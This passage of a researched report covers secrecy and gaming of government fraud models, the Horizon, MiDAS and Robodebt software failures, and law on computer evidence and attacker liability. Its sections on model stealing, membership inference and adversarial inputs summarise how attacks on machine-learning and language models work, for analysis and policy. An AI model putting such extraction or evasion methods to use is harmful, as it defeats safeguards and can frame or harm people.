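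In December 2025 the department published an official record of the same model, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but still withheld the model's architecture, its version number and any description of its training data. A claimant could not use the version number to get a lower score. But an outsider would need to know how complete the training data is to look for a gap like the one in Rotterdam.

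DWP is now testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department intends to keep some of the criteria confidential. It also cites Administrative Fairness Lab research that found only 21 per cent of reviews identify payment errors. Staff make the final decisions, but having to produce months of documents burdens a claimant before any decision is made.

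### Whether secrecy keeps a model hidden

Secrecy can protect a model only if outsiders cannot work out what it does. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked models on two commercial services by submitting queries. One model was a decision tree trained on German credit records. For each query, the service returned a confidence figure that largely identified where in the tree the record had ended up. The researchers could find the rules the tree used to sort records by changing one detail at a time and watching for a new figure. They copied the tree with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes.

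Removing the confidence figures made such attacks harder but did not stop them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported recovering one complete layer from each of two OpenAI language models for less than $20. Most of each model remained hidden, but attackers often need only a rough substitute for a model to evade it.

Welfare recipients in Rotterdam had far less information and could not have copied the city's model in ten minutes. They never saw their scores, and because the model added up the results of 500 decision trees, even an exact score would not have revealed the path through any one tree. Recipients learned at most that the city was investigating them, which could also have resulted from a tip-off or a random check.

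A gang filing hundreds of claims with DWP could learn more about its fraud model than a lone claimant could. The department says that when the model refers a request and an official approves it, the payment typically arrives one day later than a payment approved automatically. This delay is only weak evidence that the model referred a request, because other fraud controls cause a similar delay and DWP also sends randomly chosen requests to officials. But a large gang can average over many claims, so secrecy is likely to be most effective against lone claimants, who pose the least threat.

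Publishing a model can also let outsiders work out whose records trained it. For *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained imitation models on similar data. They then trained another model to distinguish the imitations' responses to records used in their training from their responses to other records. On shopping records, the attack was right 94 per cent of the time against a model built with Google's service and 74 per cent against one built with Amazon's, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

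An average like this can mislead. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that researchers should instead measure how many people an attack correctly identifies while wrongly identifying almost no one else. Results also depend heavily on the model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks on large language models mostly did little better than guessing. The risk is generally greater when a model fits its training records much more closely than new ones.

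In Rotterdam, showing that someone was in the model's training data would reveal that the city had investigated them, which is a better reason for caution than the risk of gaming. An attacker would normally need most of the 315 facts about a person to test whether they were in the data. A neighbour is unlikely to have these, but a municipal employee might. A city could try this attack on its own model before releasing it. If the attack succeeded, the city could withhold the model file and still publish the list of inputs and the results of tests for bias.

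Information can also leak without an attack. Rotterdam refused to give the journalists its training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising each variable instead. The code behind the charts contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city later confirmed that including them was a mistake.

### How far gaming justifies secrecy

In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe a series of moves and countermoves. A model relies on proxies for something hard to measure, people change the proxies to get better treatment, and the designers respond. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that disclosure laws affect this contest and should account for its effects on accuracy and fairness. Their analysis supports secrecy where gaming would make a model much less accurate.

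That loss of accuracy would also harm honest people. DWP says its advances model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. Suppose checks find fraud in 2 per cent of requests chosen at random and 6 per cent of those chosen by the model. To find 600 frauds, officials would have to check 10,000 requests chosen by the model. If disclosure made the model no better than chance, they would have to check 30,000, and 20,000 more honest people would wait longer for money they need. Advances fraud is also a real threat. *Advances Model*, one of DWP's data-protection assessments, quotes an official count of 97,780 suspected cases by the end of 2019.

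Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that even full disclosure would let people game a model in fewer situations than officials tend to assume. Disclosure helps a person game a model only if they can change a proxy without changing what it stands for, and if doing so is worth the effort and expense. They also argue that decision-makers have an incentive to keep too much secret, because gaming harms the agency itself, while most of the harm from secrecy falls on other people.

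By this test, Rotterdam would have had little reason to hide its model's most important inputs. A recipient who learned that the model gave young women high scores could not change her age or sex. Money troubles also raised the score, and she might hide them from her caseworker, but she could then lose help with her debts. Other inputs, such as how many people share an address, are easier to misreport, but the city could have checked them against other records.

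The argument is weaker for DWP's advances model, because identity thieves can change things that honest people cannot. A gang with 500 stolen identities could submit only those whose age and nationality led to low scores. DWP told the tribunal that it worried more about organised fraud than about individuals. But a better identity check would obstruct the gang more directly than a secret list of features would. Officials could also publish the features without the exact weights or the threshold.

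The contest Bambauer and Zarsky describe can also lead to unfair models, because a designer who wants a model that nobody can game will prefer features that people cannot change, such as age and birthplace. Those features give an innocent person no way to lower her score. Rotterdam's model was hard for a real recipient to game largely because so much of her score depended on her personal characteristics.

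Officials can also limit who receives the information they disclose. A freedom-of-information release goes to everyone, including criminals. DWP could instead finish checking a claimant and then tell only her which facts had led to the referral. She could correct a mistake, and a gang would learn little from her case. A gang could still collect explanations by filing many claims, so DWP would have to verify each claimant's identity before giving one. A later legal right to an explanation would not help someone who never learned that a model had selected her.

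### When the attacker has a good reason

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Any defence that defeats one also defeats the other. If an authoritarian government buys a more robust system, the engineers who secured it have helped to identify dissidents. Most research on adversarial attacks nevertheless treats the attacker as the wrongdoer.

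Each of the main attacks can serve a legitimate purpose. A photographer can alter pictures of a demonstration so that software fails to recognise the people in them. Someone who suspects that a company trained a face recognition system on her photograph can use membership inference to gather evidence for a lawsuit. If a lender will not explain its credit model, researchers may have to reconstruct it to find out whether it depends on race or sex.

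Albert and colleagues add that defences can lead to more intrusive surveillance. In their hypothetical example, protesters cover their faces and the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters then wear clothing and glasses designed to fool the software, and the state starts identifying people by how they walk. Albert and colleagues propose that suppliers refuse to harden systems for clients who are likely to abuse them, but concede that voluntary commitments have done little to restrain the spyware industry.

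Their case study is face recognition under repressive governments. The argument needs adjusting for welfare because a claimant who gives a false address may receive money she is not entitled to, while a protester who covers her face takes nothing from anyone. Even if the claimant lied only because the model treated her unfairly, the welfare office would see ordinary fraud, and she could lose her benefits or be prosecuted. Attacking the model is therefore dangerous for the people who most need a remedy.

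The argument applies more strongly to researchers. If a benefit office limits queries, hides its scores and blocks unusual test claims, it hinders both gangs and anyone investigating discrimination. Rotterdam gave journalists the model file, so they did not have to probe the model from outside, but none of the dozens of other cities they contacted gave them the same access. An office that wants strong defences could let independent auditors submit invented claims to a separate copy of the system, changing one attribute at a time as Braun and colleagues did. The office would not have to publish the model or pay any false claims.

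## Ordinary software failures: Post Office Horizon, Michigan's MiDAS and Robodebt

Some of the worst failures of government software involved little more than addition and division, and no attack on a machine-learning model. Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, made it look as if people who ran branches had taken money. MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe.

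### Bugs and bad rules

A benefit program that deducts the same payment twice has a bug, because it departs from its design. But if the design is based on the assumption that each person earns the same amount every week, the program can follow it perfectly and still bill someone for money she does not owe. Only the officials who approved that rule can correct this kind of error.

NIST's broader definition would count both faults as bugs, but the distinction matters because an accused person needs different evidence to prove each. A bug may be visible only in the supplier's fault records, which the accused has never seen. To show that a rule is wrong, she needs to know the rule and have one example that contradicts it, such as her own payslips. Horizon's failures were mainly bugs, whereas Robodebt and much of MiDAS automated a bad rule.

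### How £8,000 became £32,000

Horizon grew out of a failed project to pay benefits by card. From late 1999 the Post Office installed it in its branches, many of which belong to subpostmasters, who run them under contract. Fujitsu supplied and maintained the system. In December 2019 the High Court judge Fraser (2019) explained its faults in detail in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*.

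One of them affected subpostmasters who also ran an "outreach" service, such as a van or a village hall that opened for half a day a week. In October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington tried to transfer £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch:

1. Horizon had logged the user out while a script that runs after log-on was still open.
2. The log-out script should have closed the other script, but left it on a list of unfinished tasks.
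3. The subpostmaster logged back in and recorded the £8,000 transfer.
4. The program checked the list, found the old script and concluded that the transfer was unfinished. It left the delivery screen open with the Enter key active.
5. Each further press of Enter recorded the same £8,000 again. After three more presses, the total was £32,000.

No extra cash had moved. If the repeats counted as cash received, a branch holding £8,000 would have appeared to be £24,000 short.

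Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in two places so that the changes cancel out. This quickly exposes a figure entered on only one side, but not a whole transaction entered twice, because both copies balance. An outsider could not tell from the accounts whether the software had repeated the transaction or the subpostmaster had entered it twice by mistake. The Post Office made that point in its defence, but Fraser thought it helped the subpostmasters, since a software fault could easily pass for human error.

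Fujitsu later found 112 possible cases of this bug between 2010 and 2015. The Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected 108 of them at the time, and the Post Office argued that two of the other four had a different cause. On the evidence before him, Fraser found that no subpostmaster ultimately had to pay for a shortfall the bug caused. The bug therefore shows how Horizon could create a false shortfall, but it does not explain the convictions. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries, some of which did not affect branch accounts.

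### From a shortfall to a conviction

At the end of each trading period, a subpostmaster had to declare that the branch's cash and stock matched Horizon's figures. The Post Office generally treated a shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt. Some subpostmasters paid from their savings, while others could not pay and signed a false declaration so that the branch could keep trading. If Post Office auditors then counted the cash, the shortfall looked like theft and the signed declaration like proof of false accounting.

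The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, and the courts presumed that its computer system, Horizon, had worked properly. A subpostmaster who blamed Horizon had to explain what had gone wrong inside it, but Fujitsu held the fault records.

Those records contained much that would have helped. One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could duplicate a transfer of cash between two positions in the same branch. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee, Anne Chambers, wrote that the underlying problem had been "around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser found that its effects lasted from 2000 to 2010 and, as far as he could tell, nobody had told the subpostmasters about it.

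In 2010 another bug affected about 60 branches. If a subpostmaster pressed "cancel" at a certain point while balancing the accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the screen but remained in the central records. Fujitsu's Gareth Jenkins described the problem in a report that September. As far as Fraser knew, the Post Office did not acknowledge the bug before July 2016, when it replied to the subpostmasters' legal claim.

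The Post Office also missed chances to find faults that Fujitsu did not know about. After a change to how Horizon archived old records, some branches' accounts included figures from a year earlier. The two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office, which wrote off the differences without asking Fujitsu to investigate. When the problem returned a year later, a branch's report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and Fujitsu's engineers found the cause within three days. By then one branch had an apparent loss of £9,799.88.

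The Post Office argued that its normal checks caught such errors. Its expert pointed to a process that corrected cash transfers about 20,000 times a year, and the Dalmellington figures give that argument some support. But someone had to notice an error before anyone could correct it. Neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu knew about the Dalmellington bug until late 2015, more than five years after it first appeared. A mediation scheme for subpostmasters who blamed Horizon had ended that March, so the Post Office answered their claims throughout the scheme without knowing about this bug.

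The subpostmasters made progress when 555 of them sued together. Their expert, Jason Coyne, worked through Fujitsu's fault records in detail, while the Post Office's expert took what he called a "high level" approach. A defendant in a single criminal trial would have struggled to pay for work like Coyne's, or to see enough of the records to know that other branches had the same problem. During the trial over Horizon's reliability, the Post Office applied to have the judge, Fraser, removed from the case, according to the main judgment, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has published.

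### Quashed convictions and compensation

Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison and some took their own lives. Courts quashed the first six convictions about a year after Fraser's judgment. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *The Overturned Conviction Scheme* reports that 111 people had claimed compensation after a court quashed their convictions.

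Case-by-case appeals were too slow for everyone else, so in 2024 the UK and Scottish parliaments passed laws that quashed convictions meeting set criteria. Scottish officials had assessed 100 cases by February 2026. The Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* reports that the law had quashed 64 convictions and left 35 in place. In the remaining case, officials deleted the record of an alternative to prosecution.

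The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's reviews of these cases were still delayed.

By 30 September 2026, the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people and settled 87 per cent of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Most of this has gone to people who lost money rather than to those with convictions. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) puts payments under the main scheme for shortfalls at £1,026 million. The two schemes for people with quashed convictions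 had together paid £387 million.

The scheme for convictions will accept new claims until 31 July 2027. An independent investigator will examine software that the Post Office used before Horizon. One of these earlier programs, Capture, already has a compensation scheme.

### Michigan's quarterly wages

Michigan built MiDAS to make its unemployment agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme (STPP, 2024). From October 2013 the system decided many fraud cases by itself. It compared the figures claimants reported each week with those employers reported each quarter, often spreading the employer's figure evenly over the quarter.

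Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for seven weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other six weeks of the quarter. She correctly reports no earnings for those six weeks. Her employer reports $7,000 for the quarter, so MiDAS calculates

7,000 / 13 = $538 a week

and concludes that she hid $538 of income in each week she claimed. Neither she nor her employer has made a mistake.

MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account that they no longer checked. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could treat the silence as evidence of intentional misrepresentation, even though the claimant might have found a new job and stopped checking the account.

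The agency could demand the benefits back and add a penalty of up to four times their value, which made this far more serious than an ordinary overpayment. If the woman had received $300 a week, the agency could demand $1,800 in benefits plus $7,200 in penalties, or $9,000 in all. It collected such debts by seizing wages and tax refunds without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General (2022).

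MiDAS also searched claims from another six years back, a state lawyer disclosed in court, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. A person might therefore have had to prove what she earned in one week of 2007, perhaps at a company that had since closed.

### What the 93 per cent error rate measures

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says this rate applied to findings that no person had reviewed before the state's review.

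The agency then turned to about 28,000 more cases. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). If that rate held for the rest, the agency would have reversed about 34,300 of 50,400 findings across the two reviews. That is 68 per cent, far below 93 per cent but still most of the accusations.

In 72 per cent of the reversals in this later review, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often failed to supply one. A reversal therefore meant that the agency could not support its accusation, though some of the people accused may have hidden earnings. But the agency should have had the weekly figures before it accused anyone.

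Appeals could have exposed the problem earlier. A state audit in February 2016 found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal probably have better cases than those who do not, so this figure does not give the system's overall error rate, but the agency should still have responded by reviewing the cases of people who had not appealed. Few of the accused got as far as an appeal, and in April the auditor found that many had never had proper notice and so could not appeal in time.

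The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. In early 2017 it settled a suit by the United Auto Workers union and others, as Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports. It promised clearer forms and said it would continue to delay collection during appeals. The agency also announced $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades.

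Compensation took much longer. Claimants filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015, and the state fought it for seven years. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek money for the violation of their rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

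Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that only about 3,200 of the roughly 40,000 people the system had accused shared the settlement. Their lawyer said all of them would receive more than they had lost. Some of the rest had lost no money to the state, but others had lost money too early to qualify. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement covered only people who first had money taken after a certain date, which the AI Incident Database gives as 9 March 2015. Someone whose wages the agency began to seize in February 2015 could have lost just as much and received nothing from the settlement.

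### Robodebt's fortnightly average

Australia began Robodebt in 2015 to recover benefits overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, so the scheme divided the recorded income evenly across the fortnights.

Take a man who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income. Averaging gives

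(13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

so the scheme treats him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight in which he claimed. To see what that does to his benefits, suppose that a person with no income receives A$550 a fortnight and loses 60 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. These are simplified rules. The scheme would calculate that he had been overpaid

0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510 a fortnight

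or A$6,630 over 13 fortnights. He received A$7,150 in total and was entitled to all of it, yet the government now wants 93 per cent of it back.

The calculation would be correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported nothing. An agency can therefore use the average to decide whom to ask about their income, but not to establish that they owe money. Peter Whiteford, who advised the Royal Commission on averaging, wrote in The Conversation that the method fails for people without standard full-time hours. He said students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Many people who need benefits have uneven earnings, so averaging was least accurate for the people it covered.

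Better procedure could have caught the error. Terry Carney, in a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student welfare programme in which officers explained a discrepancy to the student and gave them an immediate chance to correct it. Robodebt required people to disprove a discrepancy without properly explaining it, and averaged their income if they could not supply the details. The man in the example could clear himself with the 13 payslips from his job, if he had kept them.

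### Why winning one case did not stop Robodebt

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of that from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's report. But the government continued to raise debts solely from averages until November 2019. By then, the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions had rejected the method many times, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

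These decisions helped the people who had brought the cases but did not bind the government in other cases. When it lost, the government could choose not to appeal, which kept the question away from a court whose ruling would have applied more widely. Carney writes that this type of review failed because the government "gamed it". Review corrected only one in 2,000 robodebts, and only for people with the resources to pursue their case.

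In 2019 a case finally reached the Federal Court, and the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt. A class action followed, and in 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Witnesses described officials who had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage the prime minister quoted when he released the report (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

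Holmes considered a separate compensation scheme impractical, SBS reported. But the inquiry had uncovered evidence that the first settlement did not take into account, which led to a second settlement. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS News puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

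In September the government said it would exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the exemption, the compensation could have caused some recipients to lose benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that people should receive the money before the end of 2026. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company that funded the class action has appealed over its share.

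### Finding everyone who was affected

It took far longer to compensate people than to stop the two benefit systems from accusing more of them.

| System | Fault began | Turning point | Latest compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | By 2000 | High Court judgment, December 2019 (about 19 years) | Schemes still open after 26 years |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | End of automatic findings, August 2015 (22 months) | Final approval in January 2024 (over 10 years) |
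| Robodebt | July 2015 | End of debts based solely on averages, November 2019 (over 4 years) | Second settlement, June 2026 (about 11 years) |

Once officials accept that a rule is bad, they can search their records for everyone the software applied it to. Michigan had a record of each automatic finding, and Australia of each debt. These records do not show who owed nothing, because that depends on weekly or fortnightly earnings that the agency never obtained. An agency can reinvestigate every case, which may take years and depend on employers' help, or it can cancel every debt based on the rule and accept that a few people will keep money they were not entitled to. Cancelling every debt is fairer when the agency never had proper evidence.

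A bug can be harder to trace. Fujitsu could list the likely Dalmellington cases because each pouch of cash had its own barcode, so a repeated transfer left the same number in the records twice. Even so, the Post Office attributed the repeats at two of the listed branches to a batch of duplicate barcodes. Fujitsu also listed the branches affected by the year-old figures, but Fraser left open whether a later trial would reveal others. Each bug left different traces, so no single search could find all the false shortfalls that Horizon had produced over two decades.

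The compensation scheme for shortfalls therefore relies on people coming forward. It offers eligible subpostmasters a fixed sum of £75,000 so that they don't have to prove every loss, but some applicants have still been refused for lack of evidence. In October 2026 the government announced an independent review for them, and another for people who had accepted the fixed sum and now believe their claims were worth more.

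## Evidence, liability and security duties in law

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption led courts to trust the faulty Horizon software, and it let the Post Office secure convictions of subpostmasters without proving that Horizon worked. It still appears to be the law. Applied to a learned model, it may not protect an innocent defendant even when it is true, because a model can operate correctly and still produce a wrong output.

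### Who must prove that the machine erred

Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, and that there were no reasonable grounds to believe improper use had made its output inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this requirement, and Parliament later repealed it without replacing it.

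Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change. It cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who says the commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or caused by what the operator typed. Horizon's repeated cash transfers were not obvious to subpostmasters and were not their fault.

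A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a possible fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the party who has to find that evidence is often the one least familiar with the technology, as the subpostmasters were.

Keeping section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required proof that a computer was working properly before its records could be used in evidence, might not have saved the subpostmasters convicted on Horizon data. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, and held that such a witness did not have to be a computer expert. A Post Office manager could have given the same assurance about Horizon in good faith.

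On 21 January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* warns that making prosecutors prove every device works could slow down cases. It also attributes the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says a new presumption could not prevent such failures. That is partly right, but if the Post Office had been required to prove Horizon was reliable, it would have found it harder to avoid questions about the fault records.

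According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI, 2025), the ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. The presumption would still apply to a shop's security video, but not to a face match made from it.

No reform has followed so far. In February 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set admissibility requirements for computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). In September the page for the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), still showed no response 17 months after the call closed.

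### A computer that worked properly

Suppose a man tries to frame a neighbour by preparing a photograph that police software will match to the neighbour's face and leaving it where detectives will find it. At the trial, the supplier's engineer truthfully testifies that she has checked the code, the computer and the error logs, and that the software was working properly. A test of whether the software was "working properly" cannot detect this attack, because the attacker relied on the software doing what its engineers built it to do.

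The test means little for a learned model, even without an attacker. A police search of a large gallery can return innocent people when nothing has gone wrong. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption that replaced it are outdated for models that output probabilities.

Error rates are more informative, but they depend on who chose the input. Face-matching software that wrongly matches one in 1,000 ordinary photographs in a test could misidentify someone wearing specially printed spectacle frames far more often. An expert who quoted the one-in-1,000 rate to a jury would mislead them if an attacker had prepared the photograph, because the rate applies only to photographs like those in the test.

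Section 69 did mention improper use, so a defendant could have argued that feeding a doctored picture to police software qualified. A prosecutor could have replied that the detective used the software as its makers intended. A more useful test would be whether the software had proved accurate on similar inputs, and whether someone with a reason to deceive it could have chosen or altered the input.

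### Rule 707 and its uncertain future

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses in American federal courts, including those who rely on machine-learning models, to show that their methods are reliable. A party can sometimes avoid this test by not calling an expert. For example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

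Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. The committee proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases. The draft published in August 2025 applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony.

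Responses to the proposed rule were mixed. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said unexamined AI evidence was already a problem, especially in criminal cases. The American Association for Justice feared the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Other critics said the cost of technical experts would favour wealthy parties. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the proposal, predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a letter quoted by Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

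In May 2026 the committee revised the text but did not send it forward. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, and requires the party offering the evidence to notify the other side. That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could suffice, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges should usually find that a system's reliability has not been proved if nobody can explain how it reached its result, though good validation studies could overcome the problem.

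The revised rule would need a new round of public comment. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. On 15 October in Boston, the committee heard from panels of experts who struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

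The draft is a better safeguard against manipulated inputs than the English presumption. It puts the burden on the party offering the evidence, and under its note judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. A defendant could argue that tests on ordinary photographs are weak evidence of how the system handles a photograph someone had a motive to alter. But none of the note's factors refers to a deliberate attack, so the defence would have to raise the possibility itself.

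The rule would also have come too late for most people arrested after false face matches, because prosecutors dropped the cases before trial and the federal evidence rules do not apply to arrest warrant applications. Their protection at the warrant stage comes from the constitutional requirement of probable cause, which the Kentucky judge relied on when he let Osorio's suit proceed.

The committee is working on a separate rule for deepfakes. A party who challenged an item would first have to produce evidence that someone fabricated it with generative AI. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. Baker Botts reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had encountered such a challenge. Many adversarial inputs would fall outside this rule because they are authentic. For example, a photograph of a man in printed spectacle frames shows what he wore,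 and a scan of a forged identity card is a genuine scan of the card.

Ontario may act sooner, at least in civil cases. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the attorney general a proposal that would require parties who submit AI-generated evidence to disclose the AI system, how its developers trained it and the prompts used, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The Toronto Lawyers' Association had argued that existing law could cover such evidence.

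### What the attacker has to answer for

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Kumar, O'Brien, Albert and Viljöen applied American computer-crime, copyright and tort law to attacks from the research literature and found that some were more likely than others to make someone liable.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also prohibits sending a computer information or commands to damage it intentionally without authorisation, and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of data. This wording fits an intruder who adds 20 false fraud records to a benefit office's files fairly well, but it does not fit a man who walks past a police camera in spectacles printed to fool facial recognition, because he never logs on to anything and the camera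 collects his image automatically.

Ordinary offences often fit better than hacking laws because courts don't have to decide whether the deception counted as hacking. The person who got past California's identity checks went to prison for wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, and Brazilian judges punished lawyers for hidden text under the rules of court procedure.

The hacking statute matters more for researchers. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert explained that courts disagreed about the meaning of exceeding authorised access. Under a broad reading, copying a model by sending it queries could be a crime if it broke the website's terms of use, but the same act could be lawful in another part of the country. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading and argued that this would improve security,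 because researchers could look for weaknesses with less fear of prosecution.

The Court did so the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The statute covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not those who use permitted access for a bad purpose.

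The decision lowers the risk for an auditor who tests a benefit model through its public website, but does not remove it. The Court left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can. The decision did not change the offence of causing damage, so a researcher who poisoned a live model to demonstrate a weakness could still face charges. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the statute, but companies can still sue.

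The ruling weakens protection for people whose records an agency holds. An official who looks up a neighbour's fraud score out of malice may now avoid liability under this statute if his job gives him access to such scores. Prosecutors would have to rely on bribery, privacy or other laws.

### Suing the vendor or the agency

An attacker may be unknown, abroad or unable to pay. A person who has lost money or liberty will then seek compensation from the company that supplied the model or the office that used it.

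In negligence, she must usually show that the defendant took less care than was reasonable. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

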